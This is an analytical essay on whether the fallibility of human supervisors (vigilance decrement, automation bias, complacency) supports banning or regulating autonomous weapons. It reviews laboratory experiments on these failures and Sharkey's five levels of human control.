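# Limits of human attention as an argument for banning or regulating autonomous weapons

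## The supervisor's task and the three conclusions drawn from its limits

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition for international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but this one is close to the definition in US military policy, which Horowitz sets out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a long-standing role in the law of war, uses nearly the same one. Because the weapon selects its own targets, the ICRC explains in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the person who activates it does not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where. The weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, and those already in service generally run on simple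 rules.

Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a warship in 1980, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for use against missiles that have got past a fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself. The crew can halt it with an abort button, but if they do nothing it fires. A weapon that attacks unless a supervisor stops it has a human "on the loop", while one with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person approves the target. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* gives the Patriot anti-missile system as an example of the second kind, because it picks out targets and then waits for an operator to press "Confirm".

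If an operator in the loop stops paying attention, the weapon does not fire and the ship may be lost, but if an operator on the loop does so, the weapon keeps firing, at wrong targets as well as right ones. Only the second weapon is autonomous in the sense above, because it can attack without anyone's approval. Real-time supervision means watching a weapon while it operates, with the power to intervene or switch it off. According to the ICRC, almost all the autonomous weapons in service in 2019 were supervised in this way.

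*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should drop the vocabulary of loops, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same weapon can also change category with its target. According to an older U.S. Navy description, Phalanx engages missiles automatically but uses a "man-in-the-loop" system against small fast boats and helicopters. Most of the ambiguity goes away if "the loop" always means the decision to attack one particular target.

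The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), already applies to these weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would disproportionately harm civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The ICRC worries that commanders and operators will find it hard to meet these duties if they cannot foresee what a weapon will do once it is on.

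The main forum in which states discuss whether they also need new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block what most others want. In November 2026 its review conference gave a group of governmental experts two more years to work on an instrument for autonomous weapons. As A News reported, the conference left open whether that instrument will be binding.

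### What an intervention takes

Suppose the ship's gun is in automatic mode and a friendly helicopter strays into the airspace it covers. To save the helicopter, the supervisor has to notice something unusual on the display, understand that the track is a helicopter and that the gun is about to treat it as a missile, and decide to overrule the gun. She then has to act in time, and her order has to reach the weapon over a working link, such as a cable to the next deck or, if the weapon is far away, a radio channel.

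If the supervisor fails at any one of these steps, the helicopter is lost. If she succeeded at each of the four steps 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, about a third of her interventions would still fail (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This number is only an illustration, and real failures probably cluster, but it is a reason to be careful with experiments that measure only noticing.

The supervisor has little time at every step. The ICRC points out that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Stopping the gun whenever she is in doubt is also dangerous, because an unnecessary stop during a real attack may let a missile sink the ship. Civilian aircraft present a similar problem. The ICRC notes that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the current state of the aircraft.

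### Where attention fails

Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals, or the slowing of responses to them, as a watch goes on. It impairs the first step, noticing, and slower responses leave less time for the later steps. The research began with radar operators in the Second World War, whose performance dropped during long watches. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* recounts how researchers looked for a length of watch that operators could stand without their performance declining.

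People who monitor a display respond more slowly and miss more targets when the targets are rare, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, and this gets worse with time on the task. The supervisor of a reliable gun faces the same problem because the errors she is there to catch rarely happen.

Underload is having too little to do to keep one's mind on the task. It also impairs noticing, and some psychologists think it causes the vigilance decrement because the work is so monotonous that people respond automatically and their thoughts drift. Others favor an "overload" account, in which watching for rare signals is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* presents both accounts. *A vigilance decrement comes along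 with an executive control decrement* describes the overload account as predominant and the debate as still open.

The best way to redesign the supervisor's job depends on whether attention lapses because of boredom or depletion. Extra tasks should help with boredom, but they may worsen depletion, for which shorter watches look like the better remedy.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around the task. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the standard account, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A lapse of vigilance can stop a supervisor from perceiving those elements, and comprehension and projection then fail too. But a supervisor who stays alert can also lose situation awareness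 by failing to comprehend what they perceive.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Puscas partly blames a badly designed display. The controllers had noticed the aircraft, but the display gave them the false impression that it was descending towards the ship. She also reports a different kind of mistake, in which overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system led to a failure to challenge its identification of the plane.

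That mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information. It does most of its harm at the third step, deciding, when the supervisor has the facts available but goes along with the machine anyway. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it, so automation bias also does harm at the earlier noticing step.

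An omission error and a lapse of vigilance are different failures, though they can look identical to an observer who sees only that the gun fired and nobody stopped it. The formal definition of automation bias does not clarify the difference, since it describes the bias as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking". Vigilance decrement takes time to develop, and it affected wartime radar operators who had no automated adviser to trust too much. Automation bias can occur in the first minute of a watch, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* associates it with high workload, the opposite of watching an empty screen.

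Automation bias and vigilance failure overlap in what is usually called complacency, where people check a machine too seldom because it is nearly always right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* treats it as a source of vigilance failures in addition to time on task. One missed error can therefore have several causes, but the remedies differ. Training people to question the machine, or giving them a second source of information to check it against, might well reduce automation bias, but it is hard to see how either would help someone five hours into a watch on which nothing has happened.

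Policy texts often cite automation bias where fading vigilance is the real issue. The ICRC lists automation bias, poor situation awareness and a "moral buffer" (the operator shifts responsibility onto the machine) as problems of on-the-loop supervision. It does not list the decline of attention over a watch, although the same document mentions limited attention span and fatigue elsewhere. Puscas, by contrast, treats the inability to stay alert in a supervisory role and complacency as separate problems, and calls the expectation of sustained vigilance unreasonable.

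### The argument in three premises

In its barest form, the argument from human attention against autonomous weapons goes like this:

1. An autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people control its attacks.
2. Control means real-time supervision.
3. People cannot supervise reliably.

The argument concludes that no autonomous weapon is acceptable. This conclusion also assumes that unreliable supervision does not count as control, but the argument does not specify how reliable supervision must be. Few governments directly dispute the first premise. Puscas finds broad consensus among the states in the CCW that people must keep a certain level of control whatever the degree of autonomy. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

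**One conclusion accepts all three premises and calls for prohibition.** Bode and Watts come close to this position in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued twenty-eight air defence systems and examined in detail several that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles they call "minimal but impossibly complex". They want new international law based on meaningful human control. Under this standard, which the campaign group Article 36 has promoted since 2013, people must control individual attacks in substance and not only in form. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, asks for a two-tier approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict all others.

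If the full argument is sound, it supports a ban on Phalanx as well as on any future machine that hunts people through a city. This is awkward because Bode and Watts count at least 89 militaries that operate air defence systems, and those militaries are unlikely to give up a last defence against missiles. The third premise seems weaker for a gun that someone switches on for a short period, at sea, with few civilians nearby. But then the premise is not true of autonomous weapons in general, and the argument supports a ban on only some of them.

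**Better design could make the third premise false.** If people supervise badly because the job is badly arranged, engineers can rearrange it. Puscas cites a UK Ministry of Defence study which suggests keeping operators mentally engaged by having them search for defined objects or explore boundaries and anomalies. Other proposals include prompts that remind operators to check the system's status. The ICRC raises the possibility of a more demanding safeguard, in which the weapon would always alert the operator and leave enough time for a response before it attacked.

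One obstacle is what researchers call the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to have the information they need when it fails, so better engineering of a weapon may make its supervision worse. The other obstacle is speed. A ship's gun that waits for a person loses some of the quickness the navy wanted it for, a loss that is easier to accept in a slow weapon that attacks fixed targets.

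**One conclusion rejects the second premise and places control elsewhere.** People can exercise control before the weapon is on by limiting the types of target it may attack and the area and hours in which it operates. Puscas reports a classification that treats control over the weapon's parameters and control over its environment as measures separate from human–machine interaction during use. DiNapoli argues for meaningful human control through various means and at different stages of development and use. US policy also fits this conclusion, since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls for human judgment over the use of force but does not prescribe real-time supervision of every weapon.

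On this view a drowsy supervisor matters much less, because the safety of the attack depends on the commander's forecast of what the weapon will meet, not on her. That forecast may be good for the gun at sea, at least for a short time, but it is less reliable when things change after activation, such as when an airliner enters a zone the commander expected to stay empty. Bode and Watts found that operators of air defence systems could not exercise meaningful control in specific targeting decisions, even though the systems already worked within controlled parameters and environments. They conclude that the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use is the decisive element. Someone who rejects the second premise could answer that those systems needed tighter limits, or should have stayed off when airliners were nearby, but would then have to say how tight the limits must be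 before nobody needs to watch.

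## The experiments behind the claim that supervision is unreliable

Two kinds of experiment bear on the claim that people cannot supervise reliably. In the first, people watch for rare events and researchers count how many they miss. In the second, a machine offers people an answer that is sometimes wrong, and researchers count how often they accept it. The first kind best fits a supervisor on the loop, who has to notice a mistake without prompting. The second is closer to the job of a person in the loop, who has to judge a target that the machine recommends.

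### Mackworth's clock test

The wartime radar operators whose lapses prompted this research were British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter about tank crews written for the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

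Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move in single steps around a clock-like display and had to report its occasional double steps. In results published in 1948, their accuracy had fallen by about 10% after half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15, so even 15-minute naval watches would not prevent it.

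*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a Dalhousie University review of 75 years of this research, reports results from three laboratories that presented about thirty signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from near 70% to slightly above 50%. People were therefore missing between 15% and a third of the signals from the start, and an argument about weapons that cites only the decline leaves out those early misses.

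None of these percentages applies directly to supervising a weapon. Thirty signals an hour is a lot, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, so someone who waits months for a single wrongful engagement would probably do worse than these participants. But laboratory signals are often faint or brief, like the double step of a pointer, and people more easily catch strong and lasting ones, like a helicopter that stays on a radar display for a minute.

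### Lost sensitivity or more caution

A supervisor who stops fewer wrongful attacks late in a watch may have lost some of her ability to tell a helicopter from a missile. Or she may tell them apart as well as before, but want more evidence before she presses the abort button. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms (reports of a signal that is not there) as well as hits. If H is the share of signals that a person reports, and F the share of non-signals that she reports by mistake, her sensitivity is

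d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Her criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she reports anything.

Suppose a hypothetical supervisor reports 80% of signals at the start of a watch and raises false alarms on 5% of non-signals. Her d′ is about 2.5 (0.84 + 1.64). Two hours later she reports only 60% of signals, but her false alarm rate has fallen to 1.3%, so her d′ is still about 2.5 (0.25 + 2.23). She tells signals from non-signals as well as she did before, but has become more cautious about reporting them.

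Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal but lost no sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Reviews in the 1970s tended to support Broadbent. A stricter criterion almost always accounted for at least part of the decline, and sensitivity seemed to fall mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

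A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then supported the opposite view. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies, and the great majority showed some loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues divided the drop in sensitivity from the first to the last part of the watch by the statistical scatter left in the scores. The mean effect on this scale was 0.73 and the median 0.55, with a very wide spread.

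*The vigilance decrement* gives two reasons to doubt that the loss of sensitivity is real. Many of the experiments recorded very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate. Also, a person who looks away or daydreams reports nothing during that time, so her hits and false alarms both fall, and her data look like those of someone with a stricter criterion and poorer sensitivity.

The supervisor's orders should depend on why she fails to stop the gun. If she has only become cautious about stopping it, a rule that tells her to stop it whenever she is in doubt should save some of the helicopters, but it should also lead to more stops during real attacks. If her sensitivity has dropped, the same rule leads to more wrong stops for each helicopter saved. If she is not looking at the screen, the rule won't help, though an alarm might. Early researchers associated slow displays with caution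 and fast ones with lost sensitivity. An empty patch of sea is a slow display, so caution may be the more likely problem on a quiet ship.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's experiments, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who had a machine to rely on. Forty participants completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at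 catching its failures than those with the alternating one.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a smaller version of the experiment with 24 adults. Every ten minutes, the pointers on four gauges drifted out of position a total of sixteen times. The automated routine caught either fourteen of these malfunctions (87.5%) or nine (56%), and the participant had ten seconds to catch each of the rest. After the first forty minutes, people whose routine varied between these rates were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine stayed constant were still catching a low proportion. The researchers switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes, and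 the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

Within the constant group, participants whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse than those whose routine caught 56%, which fits badly with the common idea that people watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is. Complacency seemed to come from the routine's reliability staying constant, at least within that range. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with a routine that is at least 99% reliable, as one would hope a weapon would be, but they did not test one.

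These experiments are easy to overstate as evidence about weapons supervisors. The participants who did badly had two other tasks, and in the 1992 version the researchers had told them to concentrate on those. A supervisor whose only duty is to watch the gun is more like the participants who only monitored, and they did well. But even the more reliable routine of 1992 failed twice in every ten minutes, which regularly reminded participants that it could fail. A supervisor who also handles the radio, and whose gun has never yet picked a wrong target, has divided attention and no such reminders.

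### Four hours with little to do

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied a task closer to a modern military post in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*. Participants supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. Algorithms scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and the system needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on.

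Participants' reaction times to events also "generally decreased". This seems to mean that people responded faster towards the end, which looks more like practice than a vigilance decrement. The experiment is good evidence that people's minds wander in an underloaded job, but weaker evidence that they then do the job badly.

*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, Hart's thesis from Cummings's laboratory at MIT, also studied operators with little to do. They used an automated planner to help them control a network of uncrewed vehicles that had to search for targets, track them and destroy them. Operators with low vigilance performed worse than those with high vigilance, but distraction did not necessarily hurt people who managed it well. That is plausible when a short delay does little harm, such as when a vehicle needs a new instruction while its operator is looking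 out of the window. Distraction is more dangerous when a gun has misidentified a helicopter as a missile, because the gun can fire before the operator intervenes.

### Going along with a wrong recommendation

Mary Cummings had earlier built a prototype decision aid for US Navy controllers who redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In an experiment with it, people decided less accurately when the computer's recommendation was wrong, and giving the computer more of the work did not necessarily improve their performance. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, later used this result to argue for deliberate human judgment. The experiment tested a human in the loop, since the computer recommended and a person decided. It measured deference to the computer and did not require anyone to stay alert through uneventful hours.

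Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested deference on a far larger scale, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether this advice was right, and varied whether the teammate was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in the middle of it.

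Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations, and did so more often when the adviser was well tested. In the statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations, those with a moderate amount after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

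A person who switches answers may, however, be correcting a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, while guessing between two answers would have given them 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing is sensible to take advice from any source that might be more accurate. The survey therefore measures how readily people defer to a machine, and only indirectly whether they defer when they should not.

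Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed part of this problem in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same test to 236 future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison covered only cases where the algorithm was wrong in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjustment for skill in the practice rounds, AI background and several other traits, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

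Kahn and colleagues think military training probably explains the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Differences in skill or familiarity with AI could also explain it. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and people who can do a task need less advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to far more people.

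The rates at which cadets and civilians accepted wrong advice may also be too low. The paper describes a filter for trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is about what the design would yield without it (236 cadets, five easy rounds, and an algorithm in four of nine conditions make about 524 trials, and the paper reports 516). If the filter is missing, some people who appear to have resisted wrong advice had already given the same wrong answer. Applying the filter would raise both rates, and probably raise the civilians' rate more, since they were wrong more often at first. It would also weaken the paper's other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, because many of the people who "rejected" correct advice may have had the right answer from the start and no reason to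 switch.

The test covers only errors of commission. As Kahn and colleagues point out, participants never had the chance to overlook something that the algorithm had missed. The cadets also finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, too soon for most of a vigilance decrement to develop. Their scores are therefore not evidence in favour of on-the-loop supervision.

Kahn and colleagues also warn about the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine output that they should trust. Their example is the *Vincennes*. They say the Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Puscas instead reports that the crew was overconfident in Aegis and failed to challenge its identification. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so the accident is poor evidence for either error.

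People who are experienced with a machine can still show automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among pilots, who have far more training on their systems than a cadet has on an aircraft quiz.

### Hancock's objection

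The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the vigilance decrement comes from how psychologists design the task. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) summarises his view that typical laboratory displays bore people and take away their sense of agency, which real workplaces need not do. On this account, people do badly because the task cannot hold their interest, not because they have a fixed inability to keep watch, and they would do better if the job were better designed.

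Some of the older experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection* support him. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for signals, and found little or no decline over several hours. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable during the session. But when Jerison had people watch three displays, their performance declined from the first signal. And although Adams's participants did not get worse, their performance was far from perfect throughout. Changing the task can evidently prevent the decline, but people may still miss signals.

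Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that automation makes a vigilance decrement more likely, no matter how good the display is, because it shifts the operator from active control to monitoring. They also found a decrement in a study of drone operation. Researchers still dispute whether laboratory findings transfer to military crews.

The wartime radar observers are evidence that the decline also occurs outside laboratories, since Mackworth began his experiments to explain a failure that the Royal Air Force had already noticed. Their failure is easier to reconcile with Hancock's underlying point. His theory would predict that they did badly, because a radar screen covering an empty bay is dull and gives the observer almost nothing to control.

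If Hancock is right, people cannot supervise reliably when their jobs are badly designed, which favours stricter design requirements over a ban. But supervising an autonomous weapon inherently involves a loss of agency, because the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and the supervisor mostly lets it. Engineers can give her a better screen and shorter hours, but to give her back a substantial share of the decisions, they would have to take those decisions away from the weapon, and at some point it would no longer be autonomous.

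### Remedies

Mackworth tried several remedies. A half-hour break, or even a telephone call during the watch, reduced or eliminated the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Jenkins found in 1958 that 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed targets and the slowing of responses. A ship's crew could arrange breaks like these with a second supervisor. Feedback is harder to provide, because someone would have to know which engagements were wrongful to tell the supervisor, and anyone who knew that in time could stop the weapon.

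In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant supervised simulated uncrewed vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful to people who were distracted for a considerable part of the time, but may be unsuitable for people who could sustain their attention. A designer using alerts would therefore need a way to tell, during the watch, who is distracted.

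In adaptive automation, a machine takes over a task for a while and then hands it back. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested it on people who were steering, monitoring gauges and managing fuel. Participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, left one to the machine for the next ten, and then took it back. While the machine did one of the other tasks, they steered more accurately and responded faster to the gauges. Partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors, is about 0.48 for steering and 0.38 for response speed when calculated from the published statistics. Those are large effects, but each comes from only twelve people, and experiments that small tend to overestimate effects.

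The improvement also shrank with practice, and it was in the tasks people still did by hand. When the researchers asked about small errors the machine had made in its own task, participants reported 50% of them for steering, 40% for monitoring and 25% for fuel management. The measure is rough, because the researchers deliberately avoided encouraging people to look for errors. Still, the arrangement gave participants some spare capacity, and they do not seem to have used much of it to supervise the machine.

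Another approach is to make errors more common in training. People who practise on a display with many signals detect more of them later, even after signals become scarce, so crews could train on many simulated wrongful engagements. But *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which more frequent signals raised false alarms as well as hits. A supervisor who has learned to expect mistakes would probably stop more lawful engagements too.

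The evidence conflicts on how added tasks affect attention. Adams's participants kept up their performance with many sources to watch, but Loeb and colleagues found that performance worsened and the decline returned once mental demand rose beyond a rather low level. Parasuraman's participants overlooked the machine's failures only when they had other work to do. Perhaps the content of the extra task matters more than its quantity. Classifying every track on the weapon's display would keep a supervisor looking at the display, but paperwork would not.

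The designs that most effectively counter automation bias make people verify the machine's output for themselves, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. Explanations of the output can backfire if they are too simple or demand too much thought. Verification takes time, though, and the operator of a missile battery may have only a few seconds.

### What a fallible supervisor is worth

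A supervisor who misses many of a weapon's errors may still be worth having. Suppose a weapon carries out 1,000 engagements, of which 1% are wrongful. Without a supervisor, ten wrongful attacks go ahead. A supervisor who stops 80% of them leaves two. One who stops only 40% leaves six, which is a poor record but still prevents four.

A government might approve a worse weapon, one that attacks wrongly 5% of the time, because a supervisor will be watching it. If she stops 40% of its fifty wrongful attacks, thirty still go ahead. The better weapon would have made ten wrongful attacks without a supervisor.

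| Share of engagements that are wrongful | Share of these that the supervisor stops | Wrongful attacks that go ahead, per 1,000 engagements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | no supervisor | 10 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 |
| 5% | 40% | 30 |

Imperfect supervision can thus reduce harm and still be a bad reason to accept a weapon. If a share e of N engagements is wrongful and the supervisor stops a share s of those, then N × e × (1 − s) wrongful attacks go ahead. To bring the 5% weapon down to the level of the 1% weapon, she would have to stop 80% of its errors. If she stops only 40%, she can bring a weapon down to that level only if its error rate is about 1.7% or less. A government that relies on her to justify the weapon therefore needs a figure for s measured under realistic conditions. The laboratory figures are unsuitable because they come from people who faced a signal every few minutes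 or a quiz about aircraft.

The supervisor also stops some lawful engagements by mistake, which the example has so far left out. The better weapon carries out 990 lawful engagements. If the supervisor who catches 40% of the wrongful attacks also halts 2% of the lawful ones, she interrupts about twenty lawful engagements to prevent four wrongful ones. Her presence then does more good than harm only if a wrongful attack is at least five times as bad as the loss of a lawful one. That may well be true in a town, where the lawful target is a parked truck that will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be on a ship under missile attack, where a single mistaken stop can kill the crew.

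She could catch more errors by stopping the weapon on weaker evidence. She stops 40% of wrongful attacks and 2% of lawful ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. At that sensitivity, if she stopped 80% of the wrongful attacks, she would also stop about 17% of the lawful ones, or 167 out of 990. So a supervisor who misses two wrongful attacks may be no better at recognising them than one who misses six. She may just be more willing to stop an attack, and a navy that lost 167 lawful engagements this way would probably order her to stop fewer.

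## Sharkey's levels of control and the demand for deliberate judgment

Noel Sharkey thinks that human control requires someone to think about each target before the weapon attacks it. He doubts that people do so when their job is to accept or reject a machine's choice. A navy can rate a supervisor by how many wrongful attacks she stops and how many lawful ones she interrupts, but in his view a good rating isn't enough for control.

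In *Staying in the loop* (2016), Sharkey proposed classifying weapons by how people supervise them instead of by how autonomous they are. He hoped this would make it clearer who commands an attack and who is responsible for it. In 2018, he chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics critical of autonomous weapons. That year he also wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short paper for diplomats at the CCW that gives his verdict on each of five levels of control.

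### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey starts from the distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning, which Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Automatic reasoning is quick and suits routine tasks such as cycling or tennis, while deliberative reasoning is slow and suits decisions like those a diplomat makes. Deliberation uses up attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and people can override it when a situation is new or needs their active attention.

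Sharkey argues that people who reason automatically make four kinds of mistake that matter in targeting. They settle on one interpretation without doubting it. They invent causes and intentions to connect scraps of information, so they may think people loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They tend to believe suggestions and look for confirmation, and Sharkey treats automation bias as a case of this. Finally, they ignore missing evidence, so they may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf hunting his goats.

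On this account, automation bias should get worse when an operator is rushed or busy, which fits its association with high workload. But automatic processing can also help supervision. Fisk and Schneider's participants kept up their performance on a long watch because training had made detection automatic. Sharkey's argument therefore applies better to deciding whether a target is legitimate than to the earlier step of noticing that something is wrong.

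### The five levels

At level 1, which Sharkey calls the ideal, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. The commander has full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, can react to anything that has changed since it was planned, and has time to consider whether it is necessary and what else it might hit. She can also call it off quickly. Sharkey later lists these features as necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Taken literally, they would rule out a good deal of ordinary warfare that involves no autonomy. For example, an artillery crew firing over a hill can stop between shells, but it cannot recall a shell in flight and rarely has full awareness of where the shell will land.

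At level 2, a program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey would accept this if someone could show that the person deliberates before choosing. He is wary of ranked lists, because a hurried operator will tend to take whatever is at the top.

At level 3, the program selects one target and a person must approve it. Sharkey finds this level unacceptable and cites Mary Cummings's Tomahawk experiment as his evidence.

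At level 4, the program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey rejects this too, because a short deadline leaves no time for doubt and the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which in his view undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. He also cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq.

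At level 5, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement. The 2018 paper rejects this level only because such weapons are autonomous, which will not persuade anyone who does not already object to autonomy. Sharkey gave fuller reasons in the 2016 chapter, writing that nobody can guarantee for the foreseeable future that autonomous weapons will comply with IHL, "except perhaps in some very narrowly subscribed circumstances", and that their unpredictability makes them hard to review before use. The 2018 paper does not repeat the exception.

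### Why approval is not enough for him

Patriot is a level 3 weapon when it waits for an operator's approval, so Sharkey's argument counts against more than autonomous weapons. The argument is also harder to defend at this level than at the others. People decide worse when the computer is wrong, but whether its advice does harm overall also depends on how often the computer is right and how much it helps then. The West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of cases, which suggests that wrong advice can do fairly little harm to some people's decisions on some tasks.

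The line between levels 2 and 3 is also less sharp than Sharkey's verdicts imply. He worries about a lack of time and attention, and the number of targets on the screen is a poor measure of either. An operator with one proposed target, an hour to spare and her own view of the area may deliberate more than an operator who has ten seconds to pick from a list of five. Sharkey could reply that a single suggestion gives her nothing to compare it with, so she is more likely to look only for confirmation. That is plausible, but he also warns about ranked lists, so the difference is one of degree.

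### Does the evidence against approval count against a veto?

In one respect it should count even more strongly. An operator at level 3 must act before a wrong attack can happen. If people go along with a machine when they have to press a button to do so, they will presumably go along with it at least as often when they don't have to do anything.

But a veto can also fail in ways that Cummings's experiment did not measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when the machine picks a wrong target, the operator fails to respond in time in 20% of cases and wrongly agrees with the machine in 30% of the rest. If the weapon needs her approval, the wrong attack goes ahead in 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.3). If it attacks unless she objects, the wrong attack also goes ahead whenever she fails to respond, which raises the total to 44%. The Tomahawk result is relevant to the 24%. The other 20 percentage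 points come from slowness and inattention, and the evidence for those comes from the monitoring and vigilance experiments, which the 2018 paper does not use. Sharkey's case against the veto is therefore probably stronger than he made it.

Navies like the veto because, if the operator were equally slow with real missiles, a gun that needed her approval would fail to fire at a fifth of them.

Sharkey presents the Patriot shootdowns as errors caused by the demand for a fast veto, but the example is weaker support because he does not say which mode the batteries were in. If an operator had to confirm each launch, the accidents were errors in approving attacks under time pressure, which is a problem at level 3.

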